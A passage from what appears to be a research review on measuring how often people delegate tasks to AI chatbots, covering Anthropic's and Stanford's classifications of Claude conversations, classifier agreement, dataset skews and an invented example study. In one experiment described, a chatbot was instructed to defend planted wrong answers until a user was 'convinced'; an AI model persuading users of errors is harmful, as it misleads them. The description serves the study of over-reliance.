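The 44% figure could be too low or too high. When a segment showed signs of several modes, the coders chose the less reliant one, so a single good question could move a mostly passive segment out of the passive category. The researchers also excluded 11 chat logs because the students had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot, and those students may have been some of the heaviest delegators. But the figure also counts a student who reads an explanation, understands it and moves on as passive, because an editor doesn't record understanding.

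Because the segments are tied to pieces of knowledge, the researchers could compare them with the results of a test that students took beforehand. Students relied on the chatbot in much the same way whether or not they had already mastered the central idea involved. Jin and colleagues find this concerning, because students could have delegated what they knew and practised what they didn't. Some passive requests seem to have come from difficulty rather than indifference, since 17 of the 91 students who answered a survey said they had trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it.

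Students seldom changed their approach. A segment that was passive in both respects was followed by another of the same kind 102 times, significantly more often than by chance. One label for the whole session might have been adequate for these students, but a researcher would have to code the segments to know that.

### Counts, pastes and pauses

Counts of clicks and messages can miss a lot, even though software can make them without anyone judging what the behaviour means. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) show this in *Delegating or Doing?*. They gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Fifty of the students could do each task by hand or ask a built-in AI assistant, and the researchers told half of these fifty to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The researchers measured reliance by counting the chat turns during each task.

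Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, such as deleting a record. They found no significant difference between types of operation, and students used slightly more chat turns per task for deletions than for updates (0.39 against 0.25). They point out that people may handle risk by using an assistant more carefully rather than less often, so the result doesn't show that the students ignored the risk. "Delete Anna's post" and "Find Anna's post, show it to me, and delete it only if it's a draft" both count as one turn, although the second user has kept control of the decision.

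A count of turns is also a poor measure of how much work students handed to the assistant. Students in the group told to rely on the assistant used the chat sparingly, and some hardly used it at all. Yet the group averaged 5.7 clicks, compared with 10.0 among students who had no assistant. Dizon and colleagues explain that one successful request can replace the separate steps of finding a record, opening its page and changing it. Counting turns would also make a student who needs three messages to get one record deleted look three times as reliant as a student whose first request works.

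About half of the variation in the number of chat turns was between students, and the number depended far more on the student than on which operation the task involved. This suggests that some people habitually delegate more than others, though the students had little reason to vary their approach across 16 short tasks in one application. The researchers suspect that a general tendency to trust machines explains the difference, but they didn't measure trust.

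Dizon and colleagues suggest separating careful from casual delegation by looking for requests for verification, conditional instructions and hesitation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded some of this behaviour in detail in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They used a browser extension to log the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of 77 people as they ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how far those errors affected the final work. They then looked for behaviour patterns associated with high or low scores.

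Both groups pasted text, but at different rates. In the trip-planning task, the patterns linked to high over-reliance contained five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs. The patterns linked to low over-reliance contained one to three, and people sometimes typed and deleted text after pasting. In the ranking task, over-reliant users went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read its answer once, then completed the ranking themselves. People who kept more of the errors out of their work were more likely to start by reading through the task page.

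Hesitation was a poor sign of independence. Nine participants paused for a long time over the ranking task, then typed and reworked a question to the chatbot, and this pattern appeared only with high over-reliance. Their questions were often sensible, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". In a transcript, this exchange would look like critical engagement, and Jin and colleagues' scheme counts a follow-up question as at least active use.

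However, Liu and colleagues made that outcome more likely by instructing the chatbot to defend its wrong ranking with convincing reasons. If the chatbot had admitted its mistake when challenged, the same hesitation might have led to a correction. The result still shows that asking the chatbot to check its own answer is different from checking that answer against another source, and a coder looking for verification should record which the user did.

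These patterns are associations and could have other causes. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, so they may have pasted rapidly to finish on time. Someone who knows little about a subject may also accept an error, however carefully they read, because they have no basis for doubting it. The researchers cut each session into slices of 10 to 60 seconds but gave every slice the participant's score for the whole task. Their analysis can therefore show which behaviour was common among people who kept the errors, but not which paste brought an error in or whether the person had read the paragraph first.

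## How common is delegation, and why do the counts differ?

Estimates of the share of Claude use that is delegative range from 18% to 77%. The lowest comes from Stanford's analysis of ordinary chats in 2026, and the highest from Anthropic's analysis of business use in 2025. The analyses cover different products and define delegation differently.

### Anthropic's counts for ordinary chat

Anthropic's longest series covers Claude.ai, its consumer chat product, and uses the same five collaboration modes throughout. The automation share is the combined share of directive and feedback loop conversations.

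| Sample | Directive | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (dated January 2025 in later reports) | 27% | 41%; first published as 43% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 13–20, 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 5–12, 2026 | – | About 44%, if 3% again fitted neither group | 53% |

Handa and colleagues published the 43% figure, and Anthropic later gave 41%. The earlier figure probably left out conversations that fitted none of the five modes. If those were about 3% of the total, excluding them would raise 41% to about 42%, and rounding could account for the rest. The automation and augmentation figures for August 2025 are derived from the changes Anthropic reported three months later. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported the 53% figure for February.

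In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation, which suggested people were handing over more whole tasks as the models improved. By November, the directive share had fallen by seven percentage points. Anthropic still believes the underlying trend is towards automation, because the November share was higher than the first one, but thinks the August figure exaggerated its speed. The evidence for a trend is weak, because each sample covers a single week and, if the February estimate is right, the automation share rose by only about three points in more than a year.

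Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and a memory that persists between chats, may have encouraged collaboration in the autumn of 2025. The drop in automation appeared across many kinds of work, so a change in the mix of tasks can't easily explain it. However, Anthropic had switched the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It describes the effects of such switches as modest but doesn't say how much of this drop came from the new classifier.

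The people using Claude changed too. Anthropic's February sample overlapped with its Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. School holidays explain part of the fall in coursework. It fell 12 points in countries where most students were on a break and 5 points where they were in term. With so much else changing, a one-point rise in augmentation is weak evidence that individual users were delegating less.

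Programmers were also moving their work out of the chat window. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the traffic that reaches Claude through other software. A move like this can lower the automation share in chat even if nobody delegates less. Suppose 45 of every 100 chats are automated, and programmers take 10 of those 45 to a coding tool. The automation share in chat then falls from 45% to 39% (35 of the remaining 90).

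Anthropic's autonomy rating rose slightly between November and February, meaning that users gave Claude more freedom to make decisions, but the augmentation share also rose slightly. The rating could be cited as evidence that delegation was increasing, and the share as evidence that it was decreasing.

Anthropic's June 2026 report uses the automation share mainly to compare groups of users and does not extend the series. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Index page still listed June 26 as its last update.

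### Business use

Companies can connect software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so their programs can send requests without a person typing them. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic (2025) classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of conversations on Claude.ai. In November 2025, the API figure was still about three-quarters, and 64% of API records were directive. Common tasks included writing sales emails, sorting messages into categories and maintaining invoice systems.

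A high share of delegation on the API is believable, since software built to process invoices probably doesn't need much back-and-forth with Claude. But the way Anthropic samples the API probably inflates that share. Each record is one request and one reply, even if they come from the middle of a longer exchange. If an employee used a company's writing tool to revise a press release five times, the sample could include only one of those revisions, and the classifier might label it directive even though a person would call it task iteration.

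Anthropic reported that automation in its API data had "decreased sharply" by February 2026. Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits one piece of programming into many small requests, each of which gets its own label, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies had handed automated work back to people. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, which is plausible, though Anthropic's own discussion doesn't establish it. In the same period, two heavily automated kinds of work at least doubled their share of API traffic: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and monitoring financial markets and proposing trades.

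Most API use was automated in November 2025, but API users gave Claude less autonomy on average than Claude.ai users did. For example, a company that has Claude sort each email into one of six folders delegates the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide, because the company has already chosen the folders.

### Why Stanford's figure is so much lower

Shao and colleagues used the Human Agency Scale to rate Claude.ai conversations dated April 25 to May 9, 2026. They found 18.2% at the two AI-led levels, H1 and H2, and 72% at H4, which they summarise as "human leads, AI assists". The remaining tenth or so were at H3 and H5. Anthropic's most recent comparable figure for automation is more than twice the AI-led share.

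Sampling differences probably explain little of this gap. Both teams randomly sampled conversations from the free and paid consumer plans and excluded those that broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also supplied the Stanford data and ran the classifiers, although the Stanford researchers wrote the questions and drew their own conclusions. Neither the Stanford sample nor Anthropic's Claude.ai series includes Claude Code, and the Stanford sample also leaves out Cowork.

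The difference in time period is also a weak explanation for the gap. The automation share would have had to fall 26 points in three months, from about 44% in February to 18% by early May. The largest three-month fall in Anthropic's series is four points. We can't rule out a sudden change, but nothing else in the data suggests one.

The remaining explanation is that the two schemes measure different things. Anthropic's classifier identifies the pattern of exchange, while the Stanford classifier estimates how much control the person kept. When a programmer runs the code and reports each error, Anthropic counts the feedback loop as automation, but it also fits H4 because Claude needs the programmer's input throughout. Feedback loops made up about 13% of conversations in November 2025. Even if the Stanford scheme treated all of them as human-led, the 32% that were directive would still be well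 above Stanford's 18.2%. If the mix was similar in the spring, the Stanford classifier must also have placed at least four in ten directive conversations at H3 or higher.

That is quite possible, and Joan's budget, with its full page of instructions, would be an example. A less reassuring possibility is the literal reading of H4 discussed earlier, which would count people as leading the work if they supplied a few personal details and delegated the rest. The Stanford figure corrects an overestimate of delegation if the first explanation is right, but is itself an underestimate if the second is. Neither team labelled the same conversations under both schemes, so the size of each effect and the conclusion that the schemes explain most of the gap are inferences.

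Shao and colleagues found that 72% of conversations were human-led, but another of their measures makes delegation look much more common. They rated how far users broke a task into parts, and 41% of conversations were at the lowest level, where the user asks for the entire output at once. Most users also described what they wanted in fairly vague terms. The researchers conclude that the prevailing approach is "autonomous delegation rather than step-by-step management".

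These findings are compatible if many people ask for everything at once and then take charge when they see the result. But 41% overestimates delegation, because a quick factual question also asks for its entire output at once. The 18.2% figure is more relevant to how often users leave Claude in control for the whole conversation, though the doubts about H4 apply to it.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

OpenAI's and Microsoft's categories are not directly comparable with either of these figures. OpenAI counts messages rather than conversations. If nine people each send ChatGPT one message asking for a finished letter, and a tenth sends twenty questions about a tenancy agreement, nine of the ten conversations are delegative, but only 9 of the 29 messages (31%) are. If the share of "doing" messages on ChatGPT is lower than the share of automated conversations on Claude, the difference could therefore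 come entirely from the unit of counting.

Microsoft's study of its Copilot chatbot uses whole conversations, but its codes don't cover who made the decisions, so we can learn little from them about whether Copilot users keep more control than Claude users do. Comparing the products would require applying the same coding instructions to transcripts from all of them.

### The same task in different products

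The amount people delegate varies greatly by product, even among products from the same company. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the autonomy gap between them comes from users delegating more on the same tasks in Claude Code.

Anthropic also compared 31 kinds of output and found higher autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of them. For scripts and snippets of code, the difference was 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Snippets are usually small, so the gap probably doesn't arise only because programmers delegate more when they are building something large.

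Claude Code had 0.37 points more autonomy than chat and Cowork, and Anthropic concludes that the product is probably a more important reason than the model. 54% of Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's most capable widely available class of model at the time, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. But when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper class, the gap was still 0.26 points.

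The design of Claude Code may encourage people to delegate, because it can keep working without waiting for the user. But users also choose the product, and someone who already wants to hand over a whole job has a good reason to choose Claude Code over a chat window. The comparison can't separate these effects. It also groups chat with Cowork, which is built for longer independent work, so the gap in delegation between Claude Code and chat alone is probably larger.

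Any figure for "Claude use" therefore depends on how much weight each product gets. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A tally of conversations counts one of their sessions the same as a two-minute chat about a recipe, although the session may contain hundreds of times as much delegated work.

### Tasks and stakes

In ordinary chat, people delegate most when they want a file. Shao and colleagues placed 58.7% of conversations about slide decks at the two AI-led levels, and 53.3% of those about converting documents to another format. The shares were 4.9% for personal medical guidance and 4.2% for troubleshooting consumer hardware. The researchers point out that slides and converted documents are well specified and that mistakes in them are easy to catch.

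The low figure for medical guidance is harder to interpret, because a person with a rash has to say where it is, how long it has been there and whether it itches, even if Claude does all the reasoning. Similarly, someone whose printer won't connect reports which light is flashing, but Claude may be doing all of the diagnosis. The figure therefore doesn't show that 95% of people who ask Claude about their health do the medical thinking themselves.

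Difficulty seems to matter less than the kind of output. Anthropic estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt, and found that the automation share was roughly the same at every level, on Claude.ai and in the API, though Claude.ai users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on more complex tasks.

Shao and colleagues also rated the stakes of each task by whether it could be undone, who would see it and how much harm an error could do. Of the Claude conversations they could assess, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, which includes contracts and regulatory filings, about 24% were high-stakes.

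Users handle a chatbot's output differently when more depends on it. They used it without any visible changes in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. The highest-stakes conversations were also longer, averaging 12.4 turns compared with 6.5 for the lowest, and users described what they wanted more precisely. These results suggest that users take more care when the stakes are higher, but the tasks also differ. A contract has more to revise than a birthday message, so we would expect a longer conversation with more changes even from a user who wasn't worried.

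The pattern also does not hold at the top of the scale. Users significantly reworked the output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones. Between the same two levels, the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. In their results, Shao and colleagues interpret this as people scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most.

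Both could be true of different users. One tenant might ask Claude to explain a clause and then call a lawyer, while another asks the same question, feels reassured and signs. Because the researchers saw only totals for groups of conversations, they couldn't check what people asked or whether the explanations changed anyone's mind. The decline in people using Claude's output unchanged is therefore better evidence that they engage with it than that they check it effectively.

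### Countries

Both research teams report that people in richer countries delegate less. In the November 2025 data, Anthropic found lower automation and lower autonomy in countries that use Claude more per person, which tend to have higher incomes. The relationship did not hold among US states, perhaps because their incomes vary less. A different mix of tasks doesn't fully explain the pattern between countries, since Anthropic's earlier work found more automated use in lower-income economies even after adjusting for task mix.

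Shao and colleagues compared the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations each in their sample, using an index from the consultancy Oxford Insights that grades how ready governments are to benefit from AI. In countries with higher scores, more users asked questions to understand the output (a correlation of 0.54) and fewer used it directly (−0.46). Claude explained and taught at about the same rate everywhere, so the difference seems to come from what users did with its help.

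The comparison covers only nineteen countries, and the result for direct use is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The index measures government readiness, which may have little to do with how people use Claude. Still, Anthropic found a similar pattern with different measures and many more countries, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

Nobody has established the cause. In poorer countries, coursework makes up more of Claude use, and early adopters are more often technical users with a specific job to do. Cost may also contribute. Someone on a free plan with a limited number of messages has more reason than a subscriber to ask for a whole essay at once instead of discussing each paragraph. That explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by comparing free and paid users within each country.

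### Men and women

The evidence on gender comes from an Anthropic survey of Claude users, linked to their sessions from mid-May to early June 2026. Among the roughly 9,700 people in the linked sample, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation. Women also spent more active time in chat than men and tended to refine their work with Claude over several rounds.

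Product choice could explain part of the difference, because the share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 points lower among women, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Even if every Claude Code session were automated, compared with 45% of the chats that replaced them, moving 6.3% of sessions from Claude Code to chat would lower the automation share by about 3.5 points, less than half of the observed difference.

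Women were only 12% of the sample, or about 1,200 people. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, so these women were regular users, and they had agreed to answer a questionnaire about AI and work. They may differ from other women in how much they delegate, so the 7.3 points shouldn't be applied to women who use ChatGPT or who open Claude once a month.

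## How far can labels drawn from transcripts be trusted?

A label can be wrong in two ways. The classifier may choose a label that a careful person reading the same transcript would not, or the label may fit the transcript but the transcript may be a poor record of what the user did. The first kind of error is easier to study, because researchers can ask people to label some of the same transcripts.

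### Agreement with human readers

Li and colleagues published an unusually detailed comparison of human and model labels for the dialogue acts in their game puzzles. One of the researchers coded 150 of the players' turns without seeing the three language models' labels. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

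| Dialogue act | Turns with this label, researcher | Turns with this label, models | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution request | 55 | 59 | 0.94 |
| Conversational acknowledgment | 12 | 14 | 0.75 |
| Common ground question | 51 | 49 | 0.73 |
| Knowledge deficit question | 32 | 19 | 0.65 |
| Think aloud | 50 | 47 | 0.62 |
| Metacomment | 21 | 10 | 0.47 |

Solution requests are easy to recognise. The totals and the kappa together imply that the models found all 55 of the researcher's solution requests and added four more. For thinking aloud, the totals are almost the same, but the researcher and the models disagreed on 25 turns, of which 14 were labelled only by the researcher and 11 only by the models. These errors nearly cancel in an estimate of how common thinking aloud is, but they matter much more when assessing a single player who sent three messages.

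Percentage agreement can mislead, as the figures for metacomments show. The researcher and the models agreed on 135 of the 150 turns, or 90%, but most of those turns obviously contained no metacomments. The models found only 8 of the 21 metacomments the researcher identified.

The researcher wasn't entirely consistent either. Their threshold for coding thinking aloud shifted partway through, so they recoded the first 65 turns without looking at the earlier codes. The two attempts agreed at only 0.40 for thinking aloud, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for the other acts. The models' errors therefore don't fully explain the 0.62, because the boundary of thinking aloud is unclear and one person's judgment is an unreliable standard for it.

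The three models' labels for thinking aloud matched each other more closely than they matched the researcher's. Agreement among the models was 0.75 for Othello and 0.81 for Connect Four, using a version of kappa for several coders. Models may label borderline cases the same way because they were trained on similar text, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with people.

Human raters sometimes agree only weakly. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's main task, and their kappa was 0.25. The classifier's agreement with each of them was similarly low, at 0.29 and 0.12. The researchers read the conversations that the classifier had called incomplete and found that many had no concrete task, such as those where the user had only written "Hi". They now treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete the task was. A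 label for delegation could go wrong in the same way, and H4 on the Human Agency Scale may already do so because of its wording.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) tried to sort 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking involved, using only the leading verb of each description. Two people who read 100 of the full descriptions agreed well with each other (0.80) but only moderately with the verb rule (0.49). The categories were clear enough for people to use, so the problem was the verb rule. Without measuring the agreement between the two people, Fan couldn't have known whether to change the categories or the method.

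Handa and colleagues published less about the five collaboration modes. Human raters checked 150 conversations and judged that the classifier had chosen the best label for 136 (90.7%). But the raters were shown the classifier's label, and it is easier to agree with a label than to choose the same one independently. A rater might accept "validation" for Martin's budget conversation but choose "feedback loop" if labeling it from scratch. The figure also isn't corrected for chance agreement, and because it combines all five modes, it could hide poor performance on an uncommon one.

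The 14 errors do not necessarily change the automation share. Labeling a directive conversation "feedback loop", for example, leaves the share the same, because both modes count as automation. But if all 14 errors moved conversations from augmentation to automation, the share in that sample would be nine percentage points too high, and Anthropic's whole series for Claude.ai ranges only from 41% to 49%. A constant error would largely cancel out in comparisons between months, but Anthropic has changed the model that assigns the labels, so the error may not be constant.

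### A perfect score on ten conversations

Shao and colleagues checked each of their questions, including the Human Agency Scale, on ten conversations from WildChat. They labelled the conversations by hand and compared their answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 56% of the time. They then used the disagreements to rewrite the instructions, and repeated this until the model reached 100% accuracy on the same conversations.

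The researchers fitted the instructions to those ten conversations, so the 100% doesn't measure how well the instructions work on others. Each correction could solve a problem peculiar to one conversation. If the classifier confused a request for a story with a request for feedback on a story, for example, a new sentence in the instructions might fix that case and cause mistakes elsewhere. A fair test would need more than ten conversations, none of them used in the rewriting. Ten would be too few because, even on new conversations, a classifier that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right in about one of every nine tests.

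The researchers measured the 56% before they rewrote the instructions, so it comes from a fairer test, but of a version they no longer use. The final version is probably better, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

Shao and colleagues also ran the revised questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and calculated how evenly the labels were spread:

normalised entropy = H ÷ log K

H is the entropy of the labels, which rises as they become more evenly spread, and K is the number of possible labels. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. The question about how users treat the output scored 0.80, and the one about the task's stakes scored 0.75.

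This check can detect a question that is of little use because almost every conversation gets the same answer, but it can't tell whether the answers are right. A classifier that chose labels uniformly at random would score close to 1, while a perfectly accurate classifier would score close to 0 if nearly all users behaved alike.

After the trial run, the researchers added a sixth point to three of the rating scales to discourage the model from defaulting to 3, the middle of five points. Anthropic's AI autonomy rating also has five points, and its averages are often around 3.5. Some of those ratings may also be defaults to the middle, which would make different kinds of use look more alike than they are.

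### Checking labels against software logs

Agentic sessions are even harder for people to check. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard, so it compared its classifiers with a stronger model and with telemetry, the data that the software records automatically. It reports that the classifiers agreed with the stronger model on "the majority of sessions", which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

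The telemetry is more independent, because it doesn't come from a model's reading of the conversation. It recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the classifier can recognise coding work, but it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received another label.

The software can record that someone deleted 40 lines, but not whether the user or Claude decided to delete them. The figures of 70% for planning decisions and 20% for execution decisions therefore need other support. Some comes from the longer chains of actions in sessions where the classifier credited Claude with most of the planning. We would expect this if the classifier were right, but also if it credited Claude just because the chain of actions was long.

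### Work that a transcript leaves out

Even a classifier that always agreed with careful readers would miss what users do after the chat. Handa and colleagues can't see whether users later edit a response, check its facts against other sources, or treat a draft only as inspiration. Anthropic's researchers also don't know whether people keep or discard the code from a Claude Code session.

Partly to learn how people use Claude's outputs, Anthropic ran 1,250 interviews with professionals through Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude conducts the interview. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 65% of respondents described AI's role as augmentative. Anthropic had labeled only 47% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentative.

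Editing and checking outside the chat could explain some of this gap, but the professionals may also do different work from the average Claude user or prefer to think of themselves as collaborating with AI. A person's overall description of their work can also differ from a count of their conversations. Someone who hands over ten short emails and spends an afternoon improving one report with Claude could reasonably call their use augmentative.

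Transcripts also leave out thoughts that users never type. Suppose two Connect Four players write, "What should I do now?" One has barely looked at the board, while the other has already chosen column 3 and wants to see whether the chatbot will suggest it too. Both messages are solution requests, and no improvement to the classifier would separate them. A transcript can also contain thinking that the user didn't do. Joan's page of budget instructions would look just as careful if she had copied it from a website.

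Another difficulty is that a conversation may not cover a whole task. If Ruth opened a new chat the next morning to ask how her spreadsheet's formulas worked, she would have one directive conversation and one learning conversation about the same budget. Someone who planned a report alone and then had the chatbot write each of its six sections in a separate chat would leave six directive conversations and no record of the planning. Shao and colleagues found that users rarely restarted a conversation after running into difficulty (0.8%), but they acknowledge that they could count only restarts within the same chat, so the figure leaves out anyone who gave up and opened a new one.

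One chat can also contain several tasks. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people for *Bowling with ChatGPT* and found that conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average. A few very long conversations probably raise the average a lot, but people evidently return to old chats. If someone uses one chat for a recipe, a complaint to the landlord and a child's homework, a single label for collaboration mode won't describe the whole chat well.

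### The help on offer and the work people do

Fan explains why even an accurate mode label is an imperfect measure of who did the thinking. Fan distinguishes the assigned condition (the kind of help a system is set up to give) from the realised allocation (the parts of the cognitive work the person actually does). A tutoring program might give only hints, but a student can click through them without thinking until the answer is obvious. Another student might get complete answers from an ordinary chatbot and check every line.

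Fan treats the actual division of work between user and chatbot as a profile, with separate entries for planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting. Joan's profile would show that she planned and verified the budget while the chatbot generated it. The label "directive" reduces this profile to one word, and Fan calls such labels "at best noisy correlates" of the actual division.

The label can depend on the product, so comparisons between products can mislead. A programmer's chat is labelled a feedback loop if they paste in error messages, but the same programmer's session in Claude Code, where they don't need to paste anything, might be labelled directive, even if they understood the code equally well and thought about it just as much.

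For experiments, Fan suggests checking whether the coded division of work varies among people given the same kind of help. If a classifier gives one label to everyone with a hints-only tutor and another to everyone with an ordinary chatbot, it is probably detecting which tool people had rather than how they used it.

Fan also notes that none of the datasets in the review records what users already know. A lawyer and a first-time tenant might send the same request for a rental contract, but only the lawyer is likely to notice a bad clause. Anthropic's later Claude Code study rates users' expertise, but it infers the ratings from the transcripts themselves.

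### Who can check the labels?

Outside researchers usually can't read the conversations behind the largest studies. Shao and colleagues received only totals for 891 clusters of Claude.ai conversations, so they couldn't check whether the user had really led the work in a conversation rated H4. Handa and colleagues' results include only tasks that appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so unusual tasks are missing.

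These limits protect users, who may have discussed an illness or a divorce, but they also restrict Anthropic's own researchers. For their human check, Handa and colleagues used conversations that users had submitted feedback on, because the company's privacy policy allowed them to read those. They acknowledge that these conversations probably differ from ordinary ones. People may be more likely to send feedback when an answer is very good or very bad, and such conversations may be easier for the classifier to label.

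Anthropic also uses Claude to label conversations with Claude, even in the Stanford study. This could be a problem because Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product helps people rather than replaces them. However, it has published figures that don't obviously serve that interest, such as the 77% automation share for business use. Shared errors are harder to rule out. If Claude misunderstands what a user wants, a similar model may make the same mistake when it labels the conversation. Researchers could check for this by giving the same transcripts to models from several companies, as Li and colleagues did with models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

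Researchers need transcripts they can read, and many use WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes it as probably the best public dataset, though not a representative one. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. They hosted the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that its users were therefore more technical than average. *Trust No Bot* (2024) says the arrangement may also have encouraged people to make more sensitive or forbidden requests.

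Hicke and Tomlinson measured WildChat's skew by comparing it with conversations from about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but only 3.5% of Copilot conversations. If creative requests are often like the one-sentence story request that Shao and colleagues rated H1, WildChat will make delegation look more common than it is among ordinary users.

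WildChat also contains many prompts that nobody typed individually. The number of conversations spiked hugely several times from September 2024, which Hicke and Tomlinson traced to identical templates for jobs such as translation. A classifier would probably label these prompts as directive, and a researcher who included them would be measuring the output of a few automated programs. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore left out the later data.

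WildChat's skew matters for the Stanford figures too, even though they describe Claude.ai. Shao and colleagues wanted to avoid WildChat's unusual users, but they developed and tested their instructions on its conversations. Instructions that work for WildChat's many stories may work less well for a question about a rash or a tax form.

Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users to donate their chat histories, which the users could request because European data protection law gives people the right to obtain the data a company holds about them. Most of those conversations presumably took place before the users had heard of the study, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start that researchers would see what they wrote. The donated conversations also averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 among similarly active WildChat users, so a classifier would have more evidence of how each person worked.

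Karnam and colleagues required donors to have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so their sample doesn't represent occasional users. People with embarrassing chat histories may also have declined to donate. The study covered topics and relationships with the chatbot, not delegation. But researchers who recruit donors can ask them what they did with a particular answer, which is impossible with anonymous transcripts. Other teams can't recheck the labels, though, because Karnam and colleagues promised not to share the conversations and to delete them within three years of finishing the project.

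## How would one measure delegation in a new set of transcripts?

The following example uses an invented study and figures, but the methods are real. Most come from research on medical tests, psychological measurement and automated text labelling. Nora, a researcher, wants to know how often adults delegate when they use a chatbot, and whether some do so habitually. She collects 12,000 conversations from 800 volunteers.

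### Choosing the construct and the unit

Nora has to decide which part of delegation to measure, because a scheme based on who produced the output will classify people like Joan differently from one based on who made the decisions. She is interested in who does the thinking, so she calls a conversation delegative if the chatbot does most of the reasoning and deciding that the task needs, and augmentative if the user does. By this definition, Joan's budget conversation is augmentative and Peter's is delegative.

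The unit to label depends on the question. Nora would label single messages if she wanted to learn what happens after a particular kind of request. But she wants to know how people handle whole tasks, so she labels conversations and later combines the labels into a score for each user. She can't recover message labels from conversation labels, because a conversation's label doesn't show which messages led to it.

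### Collecting conversations

Nora asks people to download and donate their chat histories. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) is a useful model. It covered the purpose of the study, the data requested, the remaining risk of a confidentiality breach and the right to withdraw. It also stated that the researchers couldn't delete a history later, because they would keep no link between it and the donor. Nora can group conversations by person with a random code for each donor. But if she wants to honour later deletion requests or send donors a survey, she has to keep a separate list matching donors to codes, and the form should say so. Fan adds that nobody should use the labels for high-stakes decisions about individuals, and that students who decline should face no academic penalty.

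Asking for consent changes who ends up in the sample. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared donors with non-donors among Character.AI users. People who had used the chatbot for longer or disclosed more to it were more likely to donate, while those who used it more intensely or had higher well-being were less likely. Nora should ask everyone a few questions before requesting their history, so she can compare those who agree with those who decline.

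She takes up to 20 conversations at random from each donor so that a few heavy users don't dominate the sample. The share of all conversations that are delegative can differ a lot from the average of users' shares. If one person delegates in 120 of 200 conversations and another in 2 of 10, 58% of the conversations are delegative, but the average of the two users' shares is 40%. Hicke and Tomlinson averaged their measures within each day, then within each user, and then across users, so that very active people didn't count for more.

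Nora also keeps conversations in which the user sent only one message. A person who delegates successfully may need only one, so a minimum length would remove many of the clearest cases. In Nora's data, the classifier labels 2,100 of the 3,000 one-message conversations delegative (70%), and 3,300 of the other 9,000 (37%). Dropping the one-message conversations would therefore lower the delegative share of the sample from 45% to 37%. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to drop short records. Li and colleagues required five messages from each Othello player because their measure was unstable below that.

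Because the donors exported their own accounts, Nora can be fairly sure which conversations came from the same person. Researchers who use WildChat can match conversations only by a scrambled version of each user's IP address. Several people in an office can share an address, and one person can have different addresses at home and at work. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, but still advise caution about results for individual WildChat users.

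### Writing the codebook

A codebook contains the coders' instructions for applying the definition. Clear examples such as Ruth's budget are easy to write but don't help much, since coders would probably agree on them anyway. Most of Nora's codebook therefore deals with borderline cases.

| Case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives personal details, such as symptoms or income, and asks what to do | Delegative | The details are facts that the chatbot needs, and it does the reasoning |
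| The user sends a page of exact instructions for a document | Augmentative | The user has made most of the decisions |
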